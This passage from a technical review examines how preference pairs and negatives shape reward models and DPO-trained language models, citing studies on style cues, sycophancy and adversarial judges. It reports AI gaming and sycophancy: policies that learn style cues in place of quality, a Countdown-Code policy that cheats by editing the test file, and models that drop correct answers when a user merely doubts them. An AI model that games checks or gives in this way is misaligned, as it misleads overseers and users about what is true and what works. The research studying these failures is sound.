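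An explicit reward model has no such balance, because its scores do not have to sum to one as probabilities do. Lowering the scores of the negatives therefore does not cancel out on average. Without negatives, the reward model could satisfy the loss by giving every answer the same high score. The quality of the negatives may matter more for an explicit reward than these DPO experiments suggest.

Where the negatives come from may also matter more than how bad they are. Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their pairs of best and low answers with pairs that included the starting model's own best answer out of eight. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any they got from widening the gap, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. The source of the negatives may not explain all of these changes, because the model's answer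 became the positive whenever it scored higher than the original one.

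## What a fixed pair of generators teaches besides quality

Even two models from the same family differ in some habits, which become source cues when one model writes every positive and the other every negative. In October 2026, Curci and colleagues worked out how well one such cue predicts which answer is the positive, and looked for its effects in training. All the experiments in this section train policies with DPO or similar methods, so they are indirect evidence about explicit rewards.

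### Guessing the label from one feature

Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a numbered list. Suppose that the positive generator's answers have it with probability p_c and the negative generator's with probability p_r. Someone who sees only this feature can guess that the answer with the list is the positive, and toss a coin when both answers have a list or neither does. The guess is right with probability

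p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c · p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

The first term covers pairs in which only the positive has a list, and the second covers the ties. If the negative generator writes more lists, the opposite guess is better, so in general

accuracy = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

The result holds even if the two generators don't write independently, though Curci and colleagues assume they do. Ties always contribute a half, and the share of pairs in which only the positive has a list always exceeds the share in which only the negative has one by p_c − p_r.

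Suppose the positive generator uses lists in 80% of its answers and the negative generator in 30%. Only the positive answer has a list in 56% of pairs, only the negative has one in 6%, and the remaining 38% are ties. Picking the answer with a list, and guessing at random on ties, identifies the positive 56% + 19% = 75% of the time. If the positive generator is correct 60% of the time and the negative generator 45%, picking the correct answer by the same rule identifies the positive only 57.5% of the time. Looking for lists therefore lowers the loss more than checking answers does, and it is much easier.

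Real answers differ in many features at once, and small differences add up. If each of 20 independent features appears in 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, any one of them predicts the label 60% of the time. Counting all 20 predicts it about 90% of the time.

More data does not help, because p_c and p_r are properties of the generators. A larger dataset would weaken an accidental pattern, but it makes this one clearer. Dataset averages can also hide the pattern. Suppose the positive generator uses lists in 90% of its answers to mathematics questions and 10% of its chat answers, while the negative generator uses them in 50% of both. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both generators use lists in 50% of their answers overall. A model that uses the prompt can still predict the label correctly 70% of the time, by favoring lists in mathematics and penalizing them in chat.

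### What a pool of generators changes

The bias disappears if the generators exchange roles in half of the pairs. In the first example, the difference in list rates between positives and negatives is then +0.5 in one half and −0.5 in the other, which averages to zero, so lists no longer predict the label. If the model that uses more lists writes 70% of the positives, the average difference is 0.2 and lists predict the label with 60% accuracy.

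When a judge picks the better answer from a pool of models, any model can win or lose, so these exchanges happen naturally. They still have to happen within each kind of prompt, for the reason just given. A pool also can't remove a feature that correlates with quality, as length may.

A developer with demonstrations can't swap the sources of the positives and negatives, because the expert writes every positive. Using several generators for the negatives only averages how often they show each cue. Suppose the expert uses a style marker in 95% of answers, and three generators use it in 5%, 50% and 90%. The marker correctly predicts the label 73% of the time with an equal mixture of the generators, but only 52.5% of the time with the third generator alone. For any one cue, the best generator is the one most like the expert, so mixing generators helps only if no single generator matches the expert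 on most cues.

### Training on single pairs

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, in which a language model had judged answers from many generators. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers with those of two models from one family, always treating the larger model's answer as the positive. The table shows the effect of DPO on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the fine-tuned model the original data were designed for. This model averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks before DPO.

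| Positive | Negative | Pairs with the longer answer as positive | Change in average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged answers from many models | Same pool | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 48% | −0.88 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 44% | −0.44 |

Together, the five single pairs lowered the average by 0.14 points. Length can't be the main reason, since the OLMo2 pairs had almost no difference in length and still did badly. Curci and colleagues also used a version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length, which should limit the advantage of long answers.

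They therefore looked at layout. On GSM8K questions, they recorded 11 features of each answer, such as bold text, bullet points and boxed results, and trained a simple classifier on these features to tell positives from negatives. For one of the OLMo2 pairs, the classifier scored a random positive above a random negative 83% of the time (an AUROC of 83%). For another pair, which they chose as an extreme example, it did so 100% of the time.

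The training records fit this explanation. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implicit reward ranks the positive higher, differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data and was higher for single pairs. The policies had learned to predict the labels very well without improving on the benchmarks, which Curci and colleagues call reward hacking. Some of the extra accuracy may come from a wider quality gap between positives and negatives or from fewer doubtful labels, because they had replaced every answer. They treat the gap as equal in the two kinds of data. They did not remove the style features and train again, so the evidence that these features caused the poor results is circumstantial.

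### Adding generators without a judge

If generator habits are the problem, a larger pool should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tried two pools on four chat models. The first reused seven generators from the earlier experiments. Three large ones always wrote the positives, and four smaller ones always wrote the negatives. The second had nine generators, sorted into three tiers by benchmark score, and each pair took its positive from a higher tier than its negative. The table shows how many points each policy's average over seven benchmarks changed.

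| Policy | Average of five single pairs | Best single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.55 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.82 | 1.64 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Using nine generators worked better than the average single pair for three of the four policies, but better than the best single pair for only two. Much of the gain came from IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where scores rose by 2.3 to 9.1 points. Qwen1.5-4B had the largest gain there but lost 3.1 points on GSM8K.

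The formula may explain why the benefit was modest. Only the middle tier wrote both positives and negatives, so most habits became weaker predictors of the label but still predicted it. Gemma2-27B, for example, wrote the positive in about 28% of pairs and never wrote a negative. A habit found in all of its answers and in no other model's would still predict the label correctly 64% of the time.

The comparison doesn't isolate diversity either, because the nine-generator pool also used mostly new models and a new way of ranking them. The seven-generator pool is a cleaner test, and its advantage over the average single pair was at most 0.4 points. For three of the four policies, the judged data did much better than either pool. So knowing which answer is actually better probably matters at least as much as having many generators.

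### When the policy writes its own negatives

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran an experiment closer to training from demonstrations. They used DPO to train six models of seven or eight billion parameters to be safer. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every positive and the model being trained wrote every negative. In others, a separate reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool of 11 models, or from several answers by the model being trained. They sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4o gave its highest harm rating.

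Averaged over the six models, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time after training with GPT-4o's positives, 22% with the pool and 14% with the model's own answers. The safest models came from data with a single generator. This fits the formula, since a model's own habits are equally common in its good and bad answers until the reward model selects among them. Using either many generators or only one can stop the source from revealing the label.

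The versions also differed in how answers were labeled. In the two better versions, the reward model selected the positives, while in the GPT-4o version the label recorded only the answer's source. The better results may therefore be due as much to the reward model's judgments as to matched sources.

With GPT-4o's positives, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated positives from negatives nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the likely cues from a similar dataset, whose positives were answers that people had preferred. With that dataset, the attack rate was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched how relevant the answers were to the prompt. Either these cues were not the cause, or other cues took their place. All the kinds of data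 gave similar results on general benchmarks, so the damage was confined to safety.

### A behavior that the pairs do not show

A fixed pair can also pass on a behavior that hardly appears in the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, from August 2026, studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", without naming another answer.

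The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. About half of its preference data paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B, and most of the rest came from a judged pool of 23 models. DPO raised the rate to 38% with the Qwen3 pairs alone and to 21% with the judged pairs alone. Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, so the trained policy gave in far more often than either. Geng and colleagues saw the same kind of overshoot when they trained a policy to write more headings.

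The researchers then trained 15 more policies on answers from other pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio of the two generators' rates,

ln(positive generator's rate / negative generator's rate),

predicted the trained policy's rate with an R² of 0.76, meaning that it accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Swapping the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answers lowered the policy's rate to 0.6%. But the swap also damaged the policy. Its accuracy on MMLU, the test that supplied the questions, fell from 56% to 39%, and about a fifth of its replies contained no readable choice.

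The correlation depends heavily on one model. Qwen3-0.6B almost never gave in, so the pairs that include it lie at the two ends of the scale. For the ten pairs without it, the R² calculated from the published rates is only about 0.2, though a weaker fit is expected over such a narrow range. In one exception to the correlation, Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet training with its answers as positives and Qwen3-4B's as negatives raised the policy's rate to 24.5%. Something else that changes with model size may be part of the cause.

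The kind of objection matters too. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the Olmo 3 model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, and even Qwen3-0.6B did so 59% of the time. So the pairs may have taught the policy to abandon an answer when someone merely doubts it, rather than to agree in general.

No small group of bad examples seems to be responsible. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and the researchers found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. A language model that scored every pair found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of positives and 6.4% of negatives. Removing the 60,000 examples most closely linked to the change inside the model did not make the policy give in less often, although the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63% in earlier work. The policy did give in more often with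 more data, 14% of the time with 10,000 random pairs and 31% with 75,000.

Six other methods that contrast positives with negatives produced rates at least as high as DPO's, while imitating only the positives gave a rate of 21%. The contrast therefore appears to strengthen the effect, as the log-ratio formula suggests. But the formula describes the reward on prompts like those in the training data, so it doesn't explain why training on mostly single-turn requests should change what a policy does when a user objects.

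### What pairs of reasoning answers teach

Mathematical reasoning makes it easier to check whether the pairs teach correctness. *Decomposing the Delta* tested this by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs in which Nemotron-4B wrote both answers. Using one generator for both answers rules out the kind of source cue that Curci and colleagues describe. The researchers trained the policy on the same 3,500 problems with each combination of right and wrong answers. Its average on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct positives with incorrect negatives worked best, but even training the policy to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved its average.

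The paper concludes that much of what the policy learns is about the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That is possible, but preferring wrong answers to right ones should usually mean preferring worse reasoning too. The differences are also small, and the improvement may instead come from some general effect of the training. Training with randomly assigned labels would be a useful check.

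To look at the reasoning itself, the researchers asked a language model to rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five points:

- whether it used the facts in the problem correctly
- whether the overall plan made sense
- whether each step followed from the last
- whether the calculations were right
- how little of the text was irrelevant

They then generated all the negatives with a three-billion-parameter model, s1-3B, and varied the model that generated the positives. With stronger models, the gap between positives and negatives widened on all five ratings. For the logic of the steps, it grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. As the gap widened, the policy's mathematics scores barely changed, but its science and code scores rose, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

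Choosing pairs by these ratings reduced the amount of training data needed. On hard mathematics problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in any one rating came within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set of 16,500. The logic of the steps was the most reliable rating to choose by, but it is hard to separate from the quality of the plan because the top 1,000 pairs by each rating shared 87% of their pairs.

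This result is more encouraging than the failed filtering of sycophancy, which was not visible in any one pair and so left little for a filter to detect. A judge can see a gap in reasoning within a single pair, so choosing pairs can widen that gap.

### Why single pairs work in some experiments and not others

Geng and colleagues matched the results of judged data using a single pair of small Qwen models, and Olmo 3's developers used the same idea in part of a successful recipe. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since reported gains too, in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers to school mathematics questions from three pairs of weaker models. Its average on four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the pair, and Tülu-3-8B improved by similar amounts.

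The policy is one possible explanation, but neither its earlier training nor its size fully accounts for the results. Geng and colleagues started from models without preference training, whereas most of the policies that Curci and colleagues trained were finished chat models. But OLMo2-1B-SFT, which also had no preference training, gained nothing on average, while Qwen3-8B, a finished model, improved. In Curci and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as generators, policies of similar size also had opposite results. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model lost 3.0 points, while the eight-billion-parameter Aya-23 gained 0.8.

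The models that wrote the negatives may have been too strong for some policies. OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which wrote them in two of the pairs, scores 67% on GSM8K, compared with 52% for OLMo2-1B-SFT. If so, training would push that policy away from answers better than its own. Geng and colleagues explain their two harmful datasets this way. All three pairs that made OLMo2-1B-SFT worse had negatives from relatively capable models. But the best single pair for Qwen1.5-4B was OLMo2-32B with OLMo2-1B, even though OLMo2-1B is also much better than that policy at school mathematics.

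The choice of generators matters for reasons besides their size. Sun and colleagues found that one pair, the seven- and three-billion-parameter versions of the search model ZeroSearch, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two versions had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so learned different skills.

Their results also suggest that diversity is a limited remedy. Training on a mixture of the three mathematics pairs gave an average of 74.9, about the same as the mean of the three separate runs (75.1) and below the best of them. In that mixture, the larger model of each pair still wrote every positive, so no generator wrote both positives and negatives. Training a separate set of small weight changes on each pair and then merging the three sets gave 79.3. The model evidently learned different useful things from each pair, which training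 on the mixture failed to combine.

Differences in prompts and benchmarks explain less than one might expect. Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues both used a broad set of prompts. Without AlpacaEval 2, Geng and colleagues' policy would still have gained more than 4 points on average. It improved by more than 7 points on both IFEval and GSM8K, which both teams used, while OLMo2-1B-SFT barely changed on either.

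Tuning could matter more. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often did serious damage with single pairs, so they searched rates as low as 10⁻⁸. At rates that low, a policy may change very little, which would help explain why so many of their results are near zero. Yet the sycophancy experiments used 10⁻⁶ with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the policy's MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.7%. The safe rate evidently depends on the policy, the data or both.

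The cause remains open because none of these teams trained the policies from both sides of the disagreement on the same pairs with the same search over learning rates. It is also unclear how much of the problem would carry over to an explicit reward model, since nobody in these studies trained one to find out. Such a model could learn the same style cues, but it is harder to guess whether it would also prefer answers that give in to the user.

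## Near-expert negatives for reasoning: damaged expert solutions and trained critics

When an expert writes every positive and a model writes every negative, any consistent difference between their writing predicts the label. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) partly avoids this problem on reasoning tasks by having the policy write some of the positives and adding errors to the expert's own solutions to make some of the negatives. Three later methods still take all their positives from the expert, but they train the reward model alongside the policy, so the negatives become more like the demonstrations during training. All four methods train explicit rewards on demonstrations, so they are direct evidence on how strong the negatives should be, although one uses a critic that compares two answers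 instead of scoring one.

### Sorting reasoning by its answer

A reasoning trace is the written working for a problem and the final answer. Suppose every expert trace is labeled positive and every policy trace negative. Some policy traces will be correct, and a reward model can distinguish these from expert traces only by style. As the policy improves, such traces become more common, so the reward model learns more about style and less about reasoning from the labels. This is a version of Sun and van der Schaar's heterogeneity argument.

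Fanconi and colleagues instead sort the policy's traces by whether the final answer matches the expert's. They then use damaged expert traces as negatives in the expert's style.

| | Written by the expert | Written by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | Original traces | Traces that reach the expert's answer |
| Negatives | Traces with errors added | Traces that reach another answer |

The log-ratio formula shows why both changes are useful. Suppose that a style marker appears in 95% of the expert's traces and 5% of the policy's, and that damaging a trace doesn't remove the marker. The last column below gives the reward for the marker under a model that uses no other feature, assuming each class is drawn equally from its sources.

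| Labels | Marker in positives | Marker in negatives | Worth of marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source only | 95% | 5% | 5.9 |
| With matching policy traces as positives | 50% | 5% | 2.9 |
| With damaged expert traces as negatives | 95% | 50% | 2.9 |
| With both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

This balance is easy to lose. The policy generates eight traces for each demonstration. If 90% of them match the expert's answer, and training uses each trace once along with one damaged copy of the demonstration, the marker appears in 16% of positives and 55% of negatives. The marker then contributes −1.9 to the reward, which penalizes the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues describe drawing balanced batches from recent traces, which may prevent this.

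They damaged traces differently for each task. For GSM8K, whose demonstrations are human-written, a program flipped arithmetic signs, changed numbers slightly, or swapped the final answer with an earlier number. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and MedReason, a set of medical exam questions, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote plausible reasoning toward each wrong option. These ChatGPT-written negatives imitate the expert's format, but the expert traces may come from a different model, so the negatives could introduce a new cue that reveals a trace's source.

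Fanconi and colleagues' claim that their method needs no verifier (a program that checks correctness) is only partly true. When the expert's answer is right, comparing the policy's answer with it is much the same as checking whether the policy is correct. The comparison also requires short answers that a program can match, so it would not work for essays.

### How well the sorted traces worked

The reward model scores individual tokens. Fanconi and colleagues trained it on the last token only, on every 15th token, or on every token. The last-token version was the most reliable, and the table compares the percentage of problems solved with it, with imitation of the demonstrations, and with reinforcement learning from an answer checker.

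| Task | Policy | Imitation | Learned reward | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
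| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The learned reward beat imitation in seven of nine cases, but only the GSM8K gains are clearly larger than the margin of error. Outside GSM8K, the only clear difference was that Llama did worse with the learned reward on MMLU-Pro. The comparison also omits the models' scores before training. Imitating short human solutions can make a chat model worse at mathematics, so some of the GSM8K gap may reflect damage from imitation.

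The reward can also be used to choose among a policy's answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of task, model and reward version. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for a policy whose accuracy had collapsed to 38.4% when trained with a reward on every token. On GSM8K answers from the Qwen2.5-7B model trained by imitation, simply taking the most common of the 16 answers added 15.6 points, more than the 11.3 added by the last-token reward. Combining the two added 16.4.

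### What each kind of negative contributed

Fanconi and colleagues tested the parts of their method on GSM8K with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last column shows how often a correct trace scored above an incorrect one.

| Labels and negatives | Policy accuracy | Gain from selecting answers | Correct trace scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By source only | 31% | 4 points | 62% |
| Sorted by answer | 56% | 8 points | 77% |
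| With altered numbers | 58% | 10 points | 78% |
| With swapped numbers | 56% | 15 points | 84% |
| With flipped signs | 56% | 18 points | 85% |

Sorting by answer accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the policy. Damaged expert traces made the reward better at ranking and less dependent on format, but left the policy's accuracy about the same. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 with source labels to 0.47 with sorting and 0.54 with all the damage, and its correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

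The comparison does not show why sorting by answer helps. Sorting moves correct policy traces from the negatives to the positives, so the gain could come from removing false negatives, from adding positives in the policy's style, or from both. No run combined damaged traces with source labels alone. Fanconi and colleagues call the test progressive, which suggests that they added each kind of damage to the earlier ones. If so, flipped signs, which came last, may not be better than altered numbers.

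Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward could locate a mistake. They inserted one wrong number or sign into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With a reward on every token, this drop came within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But the inserted errors were of the same kinds as the damage used in training, so the test is weaker evidence that the reward can locate mistakes models make on their own.

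As the policy's traces approached the demonstrations, the reward model's accuracy on its own labels fell toward 50% in the MMLU-Pro run with Qwen2.5-7B. Fanconi and colleagues warn that this is a good sign only if the policy is also solving more problems, because a policy can lower that accuracy without improving. The finished rewards still scored a correct trace above an incorrect one between 60% and 87% of the time, depending on the task and model.

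### A critic that can call a tie

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used only expert answers, without any expert reasoning. In their method, RARO, one language model plays both the policy and the critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees that answer beside the expert's, reasons about the two, and then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains both roles, with these rewards on the two mathematical tasks:

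| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

If the critic would pick correctly with probability q, its average reward is q for picking and 0.55 for declaring a tie. It therefore maximizes its reward by declaring a tie whenever q is below 0.55, which includes pairs it can hardly tell apart. Without this option, the critic would have to guess when it saw a near-expert answer, and the policy would get a reward of 0 or 1 at random. Training would then reinforce lucky answers. When the critic declares a tie, the policy always gets 0.6, which removes this noise.

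Two other features keep training stable as the policy nears the expert. The critic compares the policy's answer with the expert's, rather than judging a single answer on its own. Half of the critic's examples also come from a store of all the policy's past answers, so that the critic can still detect tricks the policy used earlier.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks:

- Countdown, which asks for an expression that combines four numbers to make 24
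- DeepMath, a broad set of difficult mathematics problems
- writing poems, with published poems as the demonstrations

On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for imitation and 57.7% for training with a checker. On DeepMath, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without a checker and 66.2% with a checker. GPT-5 preferred poems by a model of the same size to the published ones 25.0% of the time, up from 5.9% with imitation.

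DPO with refreshed negatives did much worse. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on DeepMath, each time pairing the expert's answers with new ones from the policy. The seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.3% after imitation to 36.9% after the first round and 32.8% after the third. This is indirect evidence that negatives from the current policy are not enough by themselves.

### What the critic needs

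Cai and colleagues removed one feature at a time on DeepMath, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Critic and policy as separate models | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason before its verdict | 35.9% |
| No store of past answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the benefits of ties and of sharing one model are uncertain. The larger drops are easier to explain. Without reasoning, the critic ended up labelling every comparison a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. When the critic judged one answer at a time, the policy's reward became very noisy. Without past answers, training began to oscillate after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labelled everything a tie.

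Even in the full method, the critic called a tie in about 70% of cases after roughly 150 steps. If this figure comes from the same DeepMath setup, many ties must have involved wrong answers, because the finished policy was right only 41% of the time. A tie would then often mean that the critic had failed to identify the correct answer, and a wrong answer would receive as much reward as a correct one.

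The critic could still rank the policy's own answers, a task on which Wiliński and colleagues' eight-feature reward did poorly. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments among 16 answers to each question, with the critic as judge. This raised the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%, but left the win rate for poems at 25.0%. Training on poems was also less stable, with the critic's and the policy's rewards repeatedly rising and falling.

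### A discriminator with a correctness check

In the method that Damani and colleagues used for bug fixes, a program checks correctness and a learned reward covers everything else. The reward is

reward = pass · D,

where pass is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the output. (In one experiment, another model wrote the demonstrations.) Because the discriminator trains only on outputs that pass, correctness cancels out of the log ratio if the demonstrations pass too. In this design, the discriminator is meant to learn style.

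This makes an uninformative discriminator less harmful. If the policy matched the demonstrations exactly, the ideal D would be 0.5 for every output, and the reward would depend only on the check. Before that point, the discriminator may distinguish the policy's outputs from the demonstrations too easily, so Damani and colleagues pause its training whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs exceeds 80%. They do not plot its accuracy over time, so it is unclear how close it came to chance.

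Even with the check, the discriminator could learn the wrong features. For stories, the check was whether a language model preferred the policy's story to a human one. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely. Damani and colleagues instead gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, characters and style. Training became steadier, and the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. A policy trained with the check alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

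The discriminator can also make up for a flawed check. In Countdown-Code, the policy writes its solution to a number puzzle in one file and can cheat by editing a second file that contains the test. Cheating took over when the policy was trained with the check alone. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated about 1% of the time. Cheating appeared around step 30 but soon faded. The formula for the ideal D suggests that it faded because cheating outputs scored lower than honest ones. One in ten demonstrations contained cheating, so if half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, a cheating output gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64.

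### A judge with no check

In October 2026, Bou and colleagues removed the check as well. In their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning, a judge evaluates one answer at a time, and the policy's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer. The judge is a separate model, so it can be much larger than the policy. The table shows average scores on three tasks with exact answers. A perfect score is 1, though Countdown-Code gives 0.2 for a failed answer in the right format.

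| Task | Policy size | Imitation | Exact check | Judge of the same size | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 0.6B | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| Formula of a molecule | 8B | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

With a large enough judge, the policy did at least as well as with an exact check. On the chemistry task, however, plain imitation beat every kind of reinforcement learning. The judges also had some help from their prompts, which described the multiplication references as exact products and listed the rules for a valid Countdown-Code solution. A capable judge could therefore use what it already knew about arithmetic instead of learning from the examples alone.

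On multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell almost to 50%, but it still tended to give lower scores to answers with larger errors. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that references are always right and the policy is right 95% of the time. Even a perfect judge can identify only the wrong answers as the policy's, so its accuracy is 52.5%. But its ideal score is 1/(1 + 0.95) = 0.51 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the scores still clearly separate right answers from wrong ones.

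The signal is much weaker if the expert also makes mistakes. If the references are right 90% of the time, the policy is right 88% of the time, and both make the same kinds of mistake, the ideal scores are 0.51 for a right answer and 0.45 for a wrong one. Near-expert negatives are therefore much more useful when the demonstrations have no errors, as was the case for multiplication.

On Countdown-Code, the policy kept improving even though the judge stayed above chance throughout. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge stayed above chance partly because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, and the judge may recognize which ones the reference model tends to produce.

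Damani and colleagues also tried a discriminator without a check on Countdown-Code, and accuracy hardly improved. The amount of training may explain much of the difference from Bou and colleagues' result. Damani and colleagues made one pass over 15,000 problems, while Bou and colleagues' policy needed about 4,000 steps of 64 problems each, roughly 17 times as many, to overtake a policy trained with the exact check. Judge size can't be the whole explanation, because Bou and colleagues scored 0.718 with a judge no larger than the policy. Bou and colleagues' references were also cleaner, since they kept only solutions that passed validation.

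The hardest test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. The judge's accuracy on older abstracts stayed high, but its accuracy on new ones repeatedly fell as the policy found new ways to fool it, then recovered as the judge caught up. Biomedical experts who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side misidentified which was generated 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Five language models made that mistake only 35% of the time, so there were still detectable differences. Neither comparison measured the quality of the proposed research.

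### Real examples that are poor

An abstract can look real without being good. CoRe, a video generation method from September 2026, adds real but poor examples as a second kind of negative, so looking real is not enough for a high reward.

The arithmetic suggests that poor human answers are promising negatives for text. In the first worked example, which used a weak generator, a wrong answer with the expert's style marker scored 4.1 units above a correct answer without it. If half of that generator's answers are replaced with poor human answers that have the marker 95% of the time but are right only 10% of the time, the wrong answer's lead shrinks to 0.3 units. Among answers with the marker, the advantage of being correct rises from 1.8 units to 4.1.

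This is untested for language models. The closest evidence is from Fanconi and colleagues' damaged expert traces, which also look like the expert's work but contain errors. They improved the reward's ranking but not the policy. The mistakes in poor human answers would be more natural than those a program can insert. But these answers would usually come from different people than the demonstrations do, so they could introduce their own source cues.

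## Choosing hard negatives from many samples

Developers rarely have a stock of poor human answers, but they can sample as many answers from a model as their budget allows. They sample N responses to the same prompt, score each one, and keep one as the negative. The scores may come from an existing reward model, a verifier, or the probability the generator assigns to each response. A higher-scoring negative makes a harder pair, so developers can adjust the difficulty by choosing which response to keep, without changing the generator. If a verifier can check the answers, they can also keep the highest-scoring wrong one.

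Some recipes combine several scores to choose negatives. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes sampling several solutions to a question from the base model and rating their errors with a verifier. The recipe keeps solutions that were nearly correct and that the base model was confident in, but that the verifier rated as seriously flawed.

### What selection does to the reward

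In the log-ratio formula, the generator is whatever process produced the negatives, including any selection. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations are correct, the model is right 60% of the time, and the scorer always ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. The table shows the effect of keeping one response out of four.

| Response kept | Negatives that are correct | Worth of correctness |
|---|---|---|
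| Lowest-scoring | 13% | 4.1 |
| Second lowest | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random | 60% | 1.8 |
| Highest-scoring | 97% | −1.4 |

Keeping the highest-scoring response as the negative produces a reward that scores wrong answers above correct ones, because the negatives are correct more often than the demonstrations. If a verifier first removes every correct response, the ideal reward for correctness has no upper limit, because none of the negatives are correct.

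Selection also builds the scorer's biases into the reward. Suppose half of the demonstrations and half of the samples are long, and the scorer always scores long responses higher. Without selection, length would not affect the reward. If the highest-scoring of four samples is kept as the negative, 94% of the negatives are long and a long response loses 2.7 units of reward. If the lowest-scoring one is kept, 6% are long and a long response gains 2.7 units.

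### How often the hardest negative is a good answer

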